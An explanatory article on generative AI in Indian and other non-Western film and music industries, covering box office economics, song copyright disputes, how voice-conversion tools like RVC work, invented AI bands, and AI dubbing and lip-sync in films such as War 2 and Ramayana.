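# Generative AI in the film and music industries of India and other non-Western countries

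## How these industries work and where generative AI enters

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing text, images, sound or video and produces new material of the same kind. Film and music companies in India and many other non-Western countries now use it to copy singers' voices, dub films in the star's own voice, help write scripts and generate scenes or entire films. India makes more films than any other country, and it has no film unions strong enough to slow the change. *AI is rewiring the world's most prolific film industry*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard based on interviews with 25 people and visits to two AI studios, describes Indian studios as using AI on a scale unseen elsewhere.

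### What "non-Western" covers

The term "non-Western" covers the industries of Asia, Africa, the Middle East and, more debatably, Latin America. It is useful because most of the leading AI models come from American companies, which trained them largely on English-language and Western material. A film-maker in Lagos or Chennai therefore often works with a tool trained mostly on material from other cultures. China is already an exception, since its companies build strong models of their own.

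Otherwise the label groups industries that have little in common. Japan and South Korea are rich countries that sell animation, pop music and television drama worldwide, and a large Korean music company resembles a Los Angeles label far more than it resembles a village video producer in Nigeria. Most Latin Americans speak Spanish or Portuguese, and people have long disagreed about whether the region belongs to the West. Egypt has long exported films and songs across the Arabic-speaking world, so Cairo may influence a singer in Khartoum more than New York does.

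India has a similar gradient within its own borders. Hindi films took ₹5,504 crore (about 55 billion rupees; a crore is ten million) at the Indian box office in 2025, according to Ormax Media's *The Ormax Box Office Report* (2026). Marathi films, many of which are made in Mumbai, as Hindi films are, took ₹96 crore, and Punjabi films ₹116 crore, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *2025 India box office crosses historic 13000 crore*. For a Marathi director, the dominant outside style is as likely to be Bollywood's as Hollywood's, which matters for any claim that AI makes local cultures more alike.

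### One country, many film industries

"Bollywood" means only the Hindi industry. Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Kannada, the four big languages of the south, each have their own studios, stars and audiences. Together they took 44% of India's box office in 2025, compared with about 41% for Hindi, and they also make more films. Tamil had the most releases with 315 and Telugu had 313, out of 1,972 in all languages, according to *FICCI EY 2026 Report* (2026), a news summary of the yearly survey by the consultancy EY and FICCI, a federation of Indian chambers of commerce. The Telugu producer Allu Aravind writes in a foreword to the survey itself, EY's *Stories, scale and impact* (2026), that regional industries make over 65% of all films.

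Language separates India's film industries. An actor revered in Kerala, where people speak Malayalam, can be unknown in Punjab. The Hollywood Reporter India's *The AI Revolution Hollywood is Fearing is Already Here* describes industries with their own star systems and centres of power, each protected by the language barrier.

Films cross that barrier mainly by dubbing, in which voice actors record the dialogue again in another language. Of the 1,972 releases in 2025, 270 were dubbed versions. About 20,000 freelance voice artists make their living from dubbing, as do the coordinators who find the voices, the dubbing directors who run the sessions and the engineers who clean up the sound. Dubbing revenue varies widely with each year's hits. Dubbed southern films brought in 31% of Hindi box office in 2024 and 7% in 2025, according to Ormax Media, so a producer can learn little from one good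 year about how much a better dub would be worth.

In playback singing, a singer records a song in a studio and an actor mimes to the recording on camera. The anthropologist Amanda Weidman traces the history of this practice in Tamil cinema in *Brought to Life by the Voice*. In the 1930s and 1940s, actors sang for themselves. Producers then briefly used uncredited "ghost" voices. By the early 1950s the industry was openly acknowledging its singers, and film magazines, and later live concerts, made them famous. Many became more popular than the actors who mimed to them, and had longer careers.

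Weidman stresses that the recording equipment did not force this outcome. Hollywood had similar equipment but worked to make the voice seem to come from the body on screen. Indian audiences learned to enjoy the mismatch between voice and body. They have known for about seventy years that the voice belongs to someone else, and they usually know whose it is. A singer's voice alone is therefore usually worth more commercially in India than in America. This is a large part of why voice cloning reached Indian film music so readily and why singers there have so much to lose from it.

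### Who owns a film and its songs

A film normally belongs to its producer, the person or company that initiates and takes responsibility for making it. Directors and actors usually work for hire, and they tend to sign away the rights to every use of the work in any format, including formats not yet invented.

A film song is more complicated, because under Indian law its tune, words and recording are three separate pieces of property. Ilaiyaraaja, among the most famous composers of Tamil film music, had licensed a film company to remake "En Iniya Pon Nilave", a song he composed for the 1980 film *Moodu Pani*. The record label Saregama objected, because it had bought the rights in the film's songs from the producer. In May 2026, two judges of the Delhi High Court held that the tune belonged to the composer, the words to the lyricist, and the recording to the producer and so, through the 1980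 contract, to Saregama, according to SCC Online's *Delhi HC Upholds Injunction in Favour of Saregama India Against Ilaiyaraaja* (2026). Ilaiyaraaja could license new arrangements of his tune but not the words, which the remake also used, and the ban on the remake stayed in force. On 1 October the Supreme Court refused to take up his appeal (Thyagarajan, *Supreme Court refuses to interfere with Delhi HC ruling against Ilaiyaraaja*).

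The law is less settled than this suggests. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that a producer who pays someone to write a tune or lyric for a film becomes its first owner, unless the two agree otherwise. Saregama's counsel relied on that rule in a second case, *Saregama India Limited versus Mr Ilaiyaraaja* (2026), which is before the Delhi High Court and concerns the songs of 134 films. In February a single judge, who had read sample contracts between the label and the producers but had not heard the composer, issued a temporary pre-trial order barring Ilaiyaraaja from licensing any of the songs, including their tunes. The same judge refused to lift the order on 1 July, about six weeks after his colleagues had called a composer's right in his tune "inviolate and sacrosanct" (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court refuses to lift injunction against Ilaiyaraaja*). Kumar (2026) reports in *Ilaiyaraaja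 vs Saregama* that the judge accepted Ilaiyaraaja as the author of the music but found that the copyright had passed to the label. Two lawyers, Kumar and Badika, argue in *Ilaiyaraaja v. Saregama* that his colleagues' May ruling was mistaken because it departs from the 1977 rule.

A company that wants to license an old Tamil film tune, whether for a remake or to train a music model, cannot be certain whom to ask. Ownership of the recording is clearer, since everyone agrees that it starts with the producer and usually passes to a label.

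Composers and lyricists can also earn income from works they no longer own. Since 2012, under section 19(9) of India's Copyright Act, as printed by India Code, the government's collection of statutes, a composer or lyricist who signs over a work for use in a film has kept a claim to an equal share of the royalties from any use other than showing the film in a cinema. A lyricist can therefore claim a share when a streaming service plays the song, but not when a cinema shows the film.

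Practice often falls short of that rule. In *Music composer Abhijit Vaghani chalks out difference* (Acharya, 2026), Vaghani, who has worked on Bollywood songs for 27 years, said that Indian musicians take one payment, give up their rights, and "the label keeps everything". He defended this system because royalties come in slowly and newcomers need the money now. Amaal Mallik, a better-known composer of Hindi film songs, sounded less content in *Amaal Mallik on complicated contracts in Hindi film music* (Acharya, 2026). He said that terms differ from one contract to the next, that the main share goes to the production house or label, and that the southern industries treat composers more openly. These are two men's impressions, but they agree that most of the money goes to the label or production house.

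The singer normally owns none of the three pieces. Performers do have rights in their recorded performances, including a claim to royalties when others use them commercially. But a new recording in a copied voice need not reuse any old performance. It imitates the singer's timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice from another at the same pitch and loudness, and the film industry's copyright customs don't assign ownership of timbre to anyone. Singers who object have had to rely mainly on personality rights, which give people legal control over commercial use of their name, face and voice.

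### Fewer visits and dearer tickets

Indians made 832 million cinema visits in 2025, about a fifth fewer than the 1.03 billion in 2019. Takings still reached a record ₹13,395 crore (about $1.4 billion) because tickets cost more. According to Ormax Media, visits fell by 6% from 2024, while the average ticket price rose from ₹134 to ₹161. At the 2024 price, the same number of visits would have brought in about ₹11,150 crore, well below the previous record of ₹12,226 crore in 2023. Part of the price increase came from a shift towards Hindi and foreign films, which cost more to see, and part from special prices that southern cinemas charged for the biggest films.

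The money is also unevenly spread. Thirty-seven films passed ₹100 crore in 2025, but only three passed ₹500 crore. The largest, the Hindi film *Dhurandhar*, took ₹950 crore. Even if each of the others earned only the threshold it crossed (₹100, ₹300 or ₹500 crore), the 37 films took about 44% of the year's total, out of nearly two thousand releases. The typical producer therefore did much worse than the record total suggests. The record may be broken again, since takings for 2026 had passed ₹12,500 crore by the end of October.

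Indian films have little room to grow through wider releases. Only 3,150 of India's 19,500 postal codes have a cinema, according to the *FICCI EY 2026 Report*, and streaming services compete for the same audience. Vijay Subramaniam, who heads the talent agency Collective Artists Network, told The Hollywood Reporter India that the country has too few screens for a $200 million film to earn back its budget, but that AI might let a studio tell a story of the same scale for $50 million. His colleague Rahul Regulapati, who runs the agency's AI studio, says that AI has already cut costs to a fifth and production time to a quarter in mythology and fantasy. Both men sell the service they are describing. For Indian media and entertainment companies as a whole, EY expects AI to cut costs by 15% and raise revenue by 10% over the medium term. The two estimates can both be right, because mythology and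 fantasy films, unlike most others, spend most of their budgets on imagery that a computer can now generate.

### What a generative model is

A generative model starts as a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers give it examples with something missing or damaged, such as a sentence without its next word or a photograph obscured by noise, and the program predicts the original. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next one more accurate. The numbers come to capture many patterns in the examples, which the model can use to generate new sentences, pictures or songs. It does not paste together stored clips, although it can sometimes reproduce an example almost exactly. The examples are called training data. To show the star Mammootty, now 74, as a young man in the Malayalam film *Rekhachithram* (2025),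 for example, the film-makers fed an AI system more than a thousand photographs from his earlier years. A model trained on thousands of hours of American pop and very little Marathi folk song will produce poor Marathi folk song. Training data also raises a question of fairness, because the examples came from people who may not have agreed to their use or been paid.

### Where AI enters

Generative AI enters film music through the singer's voice. In voice conversion, one person sings and software replaces that person's timbre with another's, so a composer can use a famous singer's voice without having the singer in the studio.

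Dubbing uses related tools for speech. The director M.G. Srinivas cloned the voice of the Kannada star Shiva Rajkumar to dub the star's lines in the film *Ghost* into three more languages, then co-founded a company to do the same for others. Other software changes the actor's lip movements to match the new words. A studio that can do both cheaply has a strong reason to release a film in every major language on the same day.

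Writers use AI less visibly. The Screenwriters Association, the union for Indian screenwriters and lyricists, told The Hollywood Reporter India that many writers now use language models, which generate text, at some stage of their work, though most do not have them write the script. Members may be reluctant to admit to heavier use to their union.

Filmmakers use AI-generated images long before a film is finished. The cinematographer Siddharth Diwan wanted golden moonlight for a mythological epic but could not get colleagues to picture it from a description, so he generated images to show them. Dipankar Mukherjee, whose company Studio Blo sells such tools, estimates that about 80% of Indian films already use AI extensively to plan shots. Some filmmakers go further and use AI to generate every image in a film or series.

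Generative AI also enters through old films, where ownership rules affect who can alter them. In August 2025 the studio Eros re-released *Raanjhanaa*, a 2013 romance in which the hero dies, with an AI-made ending in which he wakes up in hospital. The director and the lead actor, Dhanush, objected in public. Eros replied that as sole financier and producer it was the film's "legal author", and the release went ahead. India's largest cinema chain, PVR Inox, told Reuters that it sold 35% of the available seats for the Tamil version that month, 12 percentage points above the 2025 average. Eros, whose Indian arm's yearly revenue had fallen by 44%, is now going through its catalogue of 3,000 titles for other films to alter.

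## Cloned voices and synthetic singing

Newspapers and record labels use "AI singing" to mean voice conversion, text-to-speech cloning, generating a whole song from a typed request, or launching an invented singer. These differ in how much a human sings, and most arguments over credit and payment depend on that difference.

### Four kinds of AI singing

In voice conversion, somebody sings the whole song. The software keeps the performance and replaces the timbre.

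In text-to-speech cloning, a user types words and a model of a particular person's voice speaks them, or sings them if the user also supplies the notes. Nobody performs the words first, so the software has to work out how long to hold each syllable and how to slide from one note to the next. *Vagdhenu* (2026), a system that chants Sanskrit verse from text, is designed to follow each verse's metre, the pattern of long and short syllables that a trained reciter keeps by habit.

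Whole-song generators such as Suno, an American service, need even less from the user. A user can ask for a devotional rock song in Hindi and get the tune, words, instruments and voice together. The voice usually isn't that of a particular singer, although the model was trained on recordings. In September 2026, a young team in Delhi used generative AI to make a song and video for Prime Minister Narendra Modi's birthday without a singer, dancers or actors, according to Hindustan Times' *No singers, dancers or actors* (2026).

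An invented singer is a character with a name, a face and a life story, to whom a company credits songs. The voice can come from a song generator or from a person whose timbre the company has altered, so listeners can't tell from the label "AI singer" whether a person sang. The voice of Hatsune Miku, a Japanese pop character introduced in 2007, is built from syllables that the voice actress Saki Fujita recorded.

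Singers copied famous voices long before AI voice cloning. Sonu Nigam, later a leading singer of Hindi film songs, recorded albums of Mohammed Rafi's hits early in his career. A mimic copies phrasing and ornament as well as timbre, but needs years of practice and can work in only one studio at a time. Voice conversion copies only the timbre, but anyone who has the voice model file can use it in any number of songs.

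### How voice conversion works

RVC, short for retrieval-based voice conversion, is a free program released in 2023 that runs on a modest home computer. It can turn a session singer's recording into a star's voice. The user first collects the star's songs and strips out the instruments with a companion program. RVC then cuts the vocals into pieces of about four seconds and trains a model of the star's voice on them.

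*Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI*, the RVC project's description of its own software, says that the developers trained a base model on nearly 50 hours of ordinary speech, so the user only has to adjust it to the star's voice. It recommends 10 to 50 minutes of audio, but says that 5 to 10 minutes will do if the recording is clean and the voice distinctive. A handful of film songs contains that much singing. The finished model is a file of about 60 megabytes, small enough to share easily.

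The user then feeds in the session singer's recording, the guide performance, and the program converts it in four steps.

1. *Extract what is sung.* A neural network called HuBERT, which learned from speech, turns each fiftieth of a second of sound into a list of numbers: 256 in RVC's first version and 768 in its second. The numbers capture which vowel or consonant the singer is producing and, ideally, nothing about whose mouth it came from.
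2. *Extract the pitch curve.* The program measures how fast the singer's vocal folds vibrate at every moment. The result is a curve that contains the notes and also every slide and wobble between them. If the star sings in a higher range, the user moves the whole curve up. Raising it by *n* semitones multiplies each value by 2^(*n*/12), so twelve semitones double the pitch and leave the curve's musical shape alone.
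3. *Look up matching fragments of the star's voice.* RVC has kept the HuBERT numbers from the star's own recordings. For each fragment of the guide performance it searches this store for the most similar fragments and mixes them in. A setting called the index rate, *r*, controls the mixture: new value = *r* × star's value + (1 − *r*) × guide's value. If a number is 2 in the guide's fragment and 3 in the star's, an index rate of 0.6 gives 2.6.
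4. *Resynthesise the sound.* A second network takes the mixed fragments and the pitch curve and produces audio. During training it learned to rebuild the star's recordings from exactly these ingredients, so whatever it builds comes out in the star's timbre.

The third step, the lookup that gives the method its name, is needed because HuBERT's numbers still contain traces of the guide singer. Without it, some of her voice comes through in the result, a fault that RVC's developers call "tone leakage". An index rate of 1 should in theory remove the leakage, but any hiss or distortion in the star's recordings then affects the output more strongly.

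### Which parts come from the guide singer

The converted voice takes its timbre from the star and nearly everything a musician would call the performance from the guide. It keeps the guide's rhythm because HuBERT's fragments follow her recording moment by moment, as *Rhythm Controllable and Efficient Zero-Shot Voice Conversion via Shortcut Flow Matching* (2025) explains. Her breaths stay where she took them, and the pitch curve preserves her slides, trills and vibrato. Emotion and accent also carry over when the software converts timbre alone, according to *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (2025), which documents a widely shared set of audio tools.

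The division is not exact. A singer's timbre differs between a belted high note and a murmured low one, so the system in *YingMusic-SVC* (2025) adjusts its representation of the target voice to the pitch. A model trained only on a star's soft ballads has to extrapolate how she would sound at full volume. Listeners also recognise singers partly by their style, and *VITS-Based Singing Voice Conversion Leveraging Whisper and multi-scale F0 Modeling* (2023) warns that keeping the guide's style can make the result sound less like the target singer.

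The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, a contest between research teams, tested timbre and manner separately in 2025. Teams had to change how a singer sang, for instance from a plain style to a breathy one, while preserving her identity. Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* that five systems' identity scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of real recordings. However, listeners matched even real recordings to the right singer only about 70% of the time, which weakens the result.

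The best system scored about 70% on style, compared with about 90% for recordings of human singers. The systems did worst on breathy singing, producing the target style 37% of the time, followed by slides between notes (43%) and vibrato (44%). Falsetto, which stays much the same from moment to moment, reached 49%. These scores depend on the method, because the ranking of the systems changed completely when listeners compared them directly with each other.

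Slides and oscillations carry much of the expression in Indian classical singing and in the film songs that draw on it. In ordinary voice conversion, a guide singer has already sung them. Without a guide singer, the software has to generate them itself, which is the part of the job it does worst.

### How good the systems are in Indian languages

Text-to-speech software has no human performance to copy, so its output shows how well the model itself can pronounce a language. *PSP* (2026) tests the accent of synthetic speech in Indian languages. One of its measures is how often a system loses the retroflex quality of consonants that a speaker makes by curling the tongue back. These consonants distinguish many Telugu words from others that sound similar to an English ear. The two best systems in Telugu, Parler-TTS and the Indian company Sarvam's system, lost this quality 33% of the time, while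 Cartesia, an American system, lost it 50% of the time. Although Cartesia had a foreign accent, it tied with Sarvam for the fewest wrong words, with an error rate under 5%.

The gap was also wider in Tamil than in Hindi. On a standard measure of distance from real recordings, Cartesia did 51% worse in Tamil, while Sarvam and Parler-TTS held steady or improved slightly. The researchers conclude that Western-built systems get worse as the language becomes less like English, though they had evidence from only two such companies.

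These results come from speech and apply only partly to singing. A Telugu guide singer pronounces the retroflex sounds herself, and conversion should preserve them, but the network that extracts them could lose them. The system in *A Comparative Study of Voice Conversion Models* (2023) uses a relative of HuBERT trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, which may blur a distinction that English lacks. RVC's lookup step could restore some of that distinction, since the stored fragments come from the star singing in her own language.

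Abhijit Vaghani, the composer who defended one-off payments, says that in his work certain Hindi words remain "very difficult" to get into an AI vocal (Acharya, 2026, *Abhijit Vaghani bats for AI in music*). A composer must then either accept the flaw or call in a scratch singer, who records a temporary version of a song before the final singer is chosen. Systems that sing from written notes also lack training data. *LAPS-Diff* (2025) describes a system designed for Hindi film singing, for which the researchers had to compile their own collection of Hindi recordings.

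### One song, two singers

If a Tamil producer wants a star playback singer who has no free dates, the star could license a model of her voice. The producer would pay a session singer for one day, and she would learn the song, decide where to breathe and how to bend the pitch in the last line, and record it. An engineer would then use the model to convert the recording into the star's voice. The audience would hear the star's timbre and the session singer's phrasing while an actress mimes.

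The way voice cloning works supports treating the session singer as the performer. Every breath and slide would stay where it is if the engineer swapped in another star's model, but all of them would change if another session singer recorded the song. On this view, the credits should name the session singer as the playback singer and the star as the source of the voice. If the song earned ₹100,000 in performers' royalties, the session singer would receive all of it, and the star would receive whatever licence fee she agreed with the producer.

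The producer would probably rather call a converted song the star's, since her name sells it. The credits then name her alone, she collects the ₹100,000, and the session singer gets only her day's fee. There is some precedent for this, because Indian composers have long used scratch singers whose names audiences never learn, but in those songs the star later records the vocals herself. In a converted song she has given no performance, so she has no obvious claim to a performer's royalty, and her income depends on her contract and her personality rights. According to *AI voice cloning* (Parmar, 2025), the Bombay High Court's 2024 interim order for the singer Arijit Singh treats vocal style and technique, as well as the voice, as the star's own. But in a converted song the technique is the session singer's, unless she is imitating the star.

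If a guide singer's own style makes a voice clone less convincing, the best guide is a good mimic who also supplies the star's phrasing. Both singers then have a fair claim to credit, since the star developed the style and the guide performed it. Joint credit and shared royalties would suit this case best, but no rule sets the shares, and the star will have much more bargaining power.

Tamil cinema has settled a similar question before. *Circulating Voices* (Weidman, 2016) recounts that Tamil speakers called playback *iraval kural*, "borrowed voices", and at first suspected it was a kind of fraud. By the end of the 1950s, the singers had credits and an award for the best of them. Today's session singer is in roughly the same position as the ghost singer of the 1940s, but audiences can never hear the session singer's voice and come to love it, as they could the ghost singer's.

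### AI covers and licensed clones

An AI cover puts a known singer's timbre on a performance the singer never gave. The best-known early case came in 2023, when an anonymous musician recorded a song and used software to turn his voice into those of Drake and The Weeknd. Fans have since made many such covers, and *Melody or Machine* (2025), a dataset for training detectors of synthetic music, gathered more than a thousand from public platforms.

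A platform that wants to find such covers needs to identify whose voice they copy, which is difficult. Desblancs and Meseguer-Brocal (2024), in *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification*, trained programs to recognise singers, partly on 176,141 songs by 7,500 singers. The programs identified real singers well but did worse on clones from YouTube, especially when trained on full songs, instruments included. They had probably learned some of each singer's usual backing music along with the voice, and people often set cloned voices over very different backing tracks.

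Parmar, an Indian lawyer, writes that consumer tools such as Jammable can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio "with up to 95 percent accuracy", but does not say what the percentage measures. RVC's developers know of no successful clone made from less than a minute of audio. Both can be right, because newer "zero-shot" systems copy a voice from a short sample without training a model of it. However, a few seconds of audio cannot show how a singer sounds across her whole range.

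Even a song's composer may be unable to tell whether a new version was made with AI. In the summer of 2026 Jatin Pandit, who composed the 1998 Hindi film song "Aankhon Se Tune" with his brother Lalit, complained that a remake for the film *Bhai Tera Star Hai* had lost the song's purity and become a dance track (Hindustan Times, *Jatin Pandit slams Aankhon Se Tune 2.0, says it seems AI-generated*, 2026). His suspicion that AI was used is based on how the remake sounds. Without a rule requiring labels to disclose their methods, such accusations are hard to prove or refute.

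Film credits sometimes name a cloned voice. The Indian film composer A.R. Rahman recreated the voices of two dead singers for the Tamil song "Thimiri Yezhuda", and the film lists both as playback singers, according to Eastern Eye. Among living singers, the simplest case is an artist who clones his own voice, because the person who sings is also the person credited. In 2023 HYBE, the Korean company behind the group BTS, released "Masquerade" by its singer Lee Hyun, under the name Midnatt, in six languages. Lee sang all six. Software from a HYBE subsidiary corrected his pronunciation using recordings by native speakers, and also turned his voice into the female voice on the track.

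### Bands and singers that companies invent

Collective Artists Network, the talent agency whose head hopes that AI will make epics affordable, launched a "spiritual rock" band called Trilok in July 2025. Its four members, Arjun Varma, Aditya Rao, Karan Tripathi and Viraj Rajan, are fictional. Their first release reworked the devotional song "Achyutam Keshavam". Filmibeat's *Collective Media Network Unveils India's First AI Spiritual Rock Band* (2025) reports the company's statement that AI alone powers the music, and exchange4media's *No partnership with Trilok* lists the vocals, lyrics, visuals and characters as AI-generated.

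A month later the agency announced a partnership with Suno, and the description of the band changed. According to Loudest.in's *India's First AI Rock Band 'Trilok' Partners With Suno*, Trilok brings "creative direction and original compositions" while Suno's tools handle generation and arrangement. The band's musicians are fictional, so if that account is accurate, people at the agency did the directing and composing without credit.

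Hundreds of critical comments, mostly from independent artists, appeared under *Rolling Stone India*'s post about the launch, according to the music distributor RouteNote. The magazine's *What Trilok's Alliance with Suno Could Mean* (2025) noted that Suno was facing lawsuits and anger from artists. After claims spread that the public broadcaster, Prasar Bharati, had begun airing AI-made music, the junior information minister, L. Murugan, told Parliament that the broadcaster had no collaboration with the band.

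Trilok still needed human musicians to perform live. At its first concert, on 11 December 2025, they played beside the avatars, wearing clothes from a retailer that was about to sell Trilok merchandise, according to EventFAQs' *AI Band Trilok Makes Live Debut, Announces Collaboration with The Souled Store* (2025).

In June 2026 Eros, the studio that changed the ending of *Raanjhanaa*, introduced seven "AI-native artists" inspired by characters from its own films, with their first singles already out, according to *Mohammed Rafi's Legacy Enters AI Era with New Music Platform* (2026). Because the characters come from its own films, Eros starts with familiar faces and an existing following. It also has no singer to pay royalties to or lose to another label.

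One person with little money can also invent a singer. The Nigerian producer Eclipse Nkasi made *Infinite Echoes* (2023), an Afrobeats album, with AI tools and an invented singer called Mya Blue. Such software lets independent musicians who cannot afford a vocalist make songs with vocals, but large agencies could use it to replace the singers they represent.

### Hariharan's objection and the composers' case

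Hariharan, a veteran playback singer in Tamil and Hindi films, accepts AI as an instrument, much like a loop that a composer adds to a track, but he objects to composers who depend on it to write the song. He answered "It's sick" when Roy Chowdhury asked him, in *Hariharan Warns Against AI Voice Cloning*, whether it was flattering or frightening for AI to recreate an artist's voice or composing style.

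His long-time musical partner, the composer Leslee Lewis, sounds more welcoming in the same interview. He recalls that people asked the same questions about computers in the 1990s, and he finds it "quite amazing" what AI can do for someone who already has a song and knows how it should sound. But he also says that nobody should use it to copy existing work, so the two men's views on cloning another person's voice are closer than their tones suggest.

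Rahman defends voice cloning, but told the news agency PTI that it should serve a purpose, have proper permissions, and not be a gimmick. Permission answers Hariharan's complaint if the wrong is taking a voice without asking, but not if it is crediting singers with performances they never gave, because the credit would still be false.

Vaghani gives a practical reason for using AI. He remembers a very famous singer who recorded a song in the studio, after which someone had to call and explain that the voice did not suit it. Now he can judge the fit with AI first, which spares both sides an embarrassing call. "I don't have to answer to anyone," he says. But this also lets a composer hear an AI version of a singer's voice perform his song before she knows he is considering her. Unless she has agreed in advance to such trials, he can reject her without her ever knowing.

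## Dubbing films with AI

AI dubbing produces a film's dialogue in another language with synthetic or converted voices, and sometimes alters the actors' lip movements to match. Voice conversion works on speech as well as singing, so a Hindi film star can deliver Telugu dialogue in his own voice without learning Telugu. India has 22 official languages, so a film needs dubbing to become a national hit, but audiences have long complained that the actors' mouths do not match the words, according to The Business Standard.

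### From one language to another

A complete AI dub begins with software separating the dialogue from the music and sound effects, so that the new voices replace only the old ones. A studio can skip this step on a new film, because its sound editors keep the dialogue on a separate track until the final mix. If only the finished mix of an old film survives, the software has to estimate which part of the sound is speech. It may leave a trace of violins under a voice or erase a door slam that overlaps a word, and a sound engineer then has to repair the scene.

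Speech recognition turns the dialogue into text and marks when each word starts and ends. It tends to fail on names, on characters who talk over each other, and on lines that switch between Hindi and English, as much Indian dialogue does. Anyone with the shooting script can correct the mistakes quickly. A streaming service that has only licensed the film may not have the script, and any error it misses ends up in every dubbed version.

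The translation has to convey idiom and register as well as literal meaning. A Hindi speaker who says *meri naak kat gayi* ("my nose got cut off") means that he has been disgraced, and a good English version would be "I've lost face". Register is harder for software because the line itself may not contain the information needed. Hindi has three words for "you": *tu* for intimates and inferiors, *tum* for friends, and *aap* for people who are owed respect. A program translating from English must choose between them whenever one character addresses another, so it needs to know the characters' relationship and when it changes. In a romance, the audience may be waiting for the couple to move from *aap* to *tum*.

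The translation also has to fit the length of the original line. Suppose an actor speaks ten syllables in two seconds and the translated line has fourteen. The new voice must speak 40% faster, drop something, or carry on after the actor's mouth has closed. Traditional dubbing writers also look for words with *p*, *b* or *m* where the actor's lips meet. When a translation cannot be both faithful and an exact match, Amazon's Prime Video tells its dubbing teams to keep the meaning. Software that alters the lips makes this choice easier, since the mouth can follow the better translation and only the length still matters.

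A person or a program then speaks the line. Ghosh (2025) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Is Replacing Voice Artists in India* that synthetic voices were good enough for user manuals, corporate videos and television promotions but could not manage the emotion that films need. They can also get the accent wrong in Indian languages, and even the best systems often lose the curled-tongue consonants of Telugu. With human performers, accent is a matter of casting and taste. The stars of the Hindi epic *Ramayana* (2026) recorded their own English lines, and some viewers of the trailer criticised their Indian accents while others defended them as authentic, according to Iqbal (2026) in *'A Lot Better Than Hindi Version'*.

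When a dubbing artist records a line, voice conversion can replace the artist's timbre with the star's. The result keeps the artist's delivery, so a flat reading stays flat. M.G. Srinivas, the director who cloned Shiva Rajkumar's voice for *Ghost*, told Ghosh that an average voice artist will not do, because the artist must get the modulation right and have a suitable bass. The model may also have to produce sounds the star has never recorded. Hindi has no equivalent of the last consonant of the word "Tamil" as Tamils pronounce it, so a model trained only on a star's Hindi dialogue has no example of him saying it.

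The last step in dubbing is altering the lips to match the new soundtrack. Subhabrata Debnath, a co-founder of the Bengaluru company NeuralGarage, showed Reuters a clip of an AI-generated character speaking English and added a German soundtrack. Within minutes, the character's lips and jaw were moving in time with the German. This is harder to do well for cinema, because viewers can see faults on a screen several metres high that they would miss on a phone.

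The makers of *Ramayana* used more human labour for the English version. In CINA Radio's *Ramayana English trailer* (2026), the producer Namit Malhotra says that voice actors, some of them the film's own cast, first recorded the dialogue. A second performer, whom he calls a "human driver", then performed the mouth movements. The team looked for drivers whose faces and lips resembled the stars', since the best voice actor may not look like the star. An AI tool then blended the new mouth into the star's face. The driver does for the face what the guide singer does for a cloned voice.

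### Three products that share a name

The press uses "AI dubbing" for three products. In a converted dub, a dubbing artist performs the lines and software gives the voice the star's timbre. In a fully synthetic dub, software generates the speech without a performer. In lip alteration, software changes the lip movements in the picture but leaves the recorded human voices as they are. A film can also combine a converted dub with altered lips.

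Films from southern India used converted dubs early on. Srinivas says that audiences could not tell Shiva Rajkumar's cloned voice in the three dubbed versions of *Ghost* from the original. Ghosh reports that *Kalki 2898 AD* and *Vettaiyan*, two southern films with national audiences, also used voice cloning, but does not say whose voices were cloned. Srinivas, who sells the service, claims that most big films released in several languages now use voice cloning, but there is no independent count to check this against.

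*War 2* used AI to change both voices and lip movements. Yash Raj Films, one of the largest Hindi studios, shot the film in Hindi with the Hindi star Hrithik Roshan and the Telugu star Jr NTR, and released it in Hindi and Telugu on 14 August 2025 (Yash Raj Films, 2025). Jr NTR recorded his own dialogue in both languages, while AI gave dubbing artists Roshan's voice for the Telugu version, according to a Bollywood Hungama report quoted by LatestLY. NeuralGarage's VisualDub software altered the actors' lips throughout the Telugu version, including Jr NTR's, because he had spoken Hindi on set, according to exchange4media's *NeuralGarage's VisualDub enables lip-sync for multi-language theatrical films* (2026), which draws on a company press release.

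The Telugu version received a certificate as a "straight" film, the trade's term for a film made in that language, according to *Indian startup claims to solve Bollywood's dubbing dilemma with AI lip-syncing*. If other studios obtain the same certificate for dubbed versions, official figures will undercount dubbing. The count of 270 dubbed versions in 2025 may already omit some.

NeuralGarage has since altered the actors' lips in *Krishnavataram* (2026), a Hindi film, for complete Tamil, Telugu and English versions. Its press release describes the changes to the picture but not who or what supplied the voices. The clearest case of altering only the lips is the German series *Maxton Hall*. In 2026, Amazon began offering a version on Prime Video with the actors' mouths adjusted to match an English dub recorded by human voice actors.

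Some fans who heard the English trailer for *Ramayana* called the voices "synthetic" and asked for real ones, according to *Ranbir Kapoor's Ramayana English trailer* (Palat, 2026). At the Los Angeles premiere, the director, Nitesh Tiwari, explained that real artists had dubbed every voice and that AI had only matched the lips, according to *Nitesh Tiwari clarifies AI is only used for lip-sync in Ramayana* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Audiences will probably be suspicious of the voices in any film that advertises AI lip-sync, so dubbing artists have a reason to want credits that list exactly what the software did.

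JioHotstar's plans are harder to classify because neither the announcement nor the press coverage specifies whether dubbing artists would perform the lines. Reliance, the conglomerate that runs the streaming service in a joint venture with Disney, announced a feature called Voice Print in August 2025. According to My Mobile India's *JioHotstar at 48th AGM*, it would combine voice cloning and lip-sync to present programmes in more languages while keeping the original vocal tone. *Jio Hotstar adds AI-powered features* (Gupta, 2025) described it as coming soon, and The Hollywood Reporter India reports that the service plans to use it for films, series and sports commentary. Fully synthetic voices seem more likely than performances by dubbing artists, given that scale and the inclusion of live sport.

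Some leading directors may prefer ordinary dubbing. S.S. Rajamouli, who made the Telugu hit *RRR*, is using human voices for the language versions of his next film, *Varanasi*, according to an unconfirmed report by Prakash (2026), in *S S Rajamouli Trusts Human Voices Over AI for Varanasi?*

### Amazon's anime dubs

The best-documented failure of a fully synthetic dub involved Japanese animation. In March 2025, Amazon had announced "AI-aided" dubbing into English and Latin American Spanish for 12 licensed films and series on Prime Video. It promised that language professionals would check the quality and that it would use the system only on titles without a dub.

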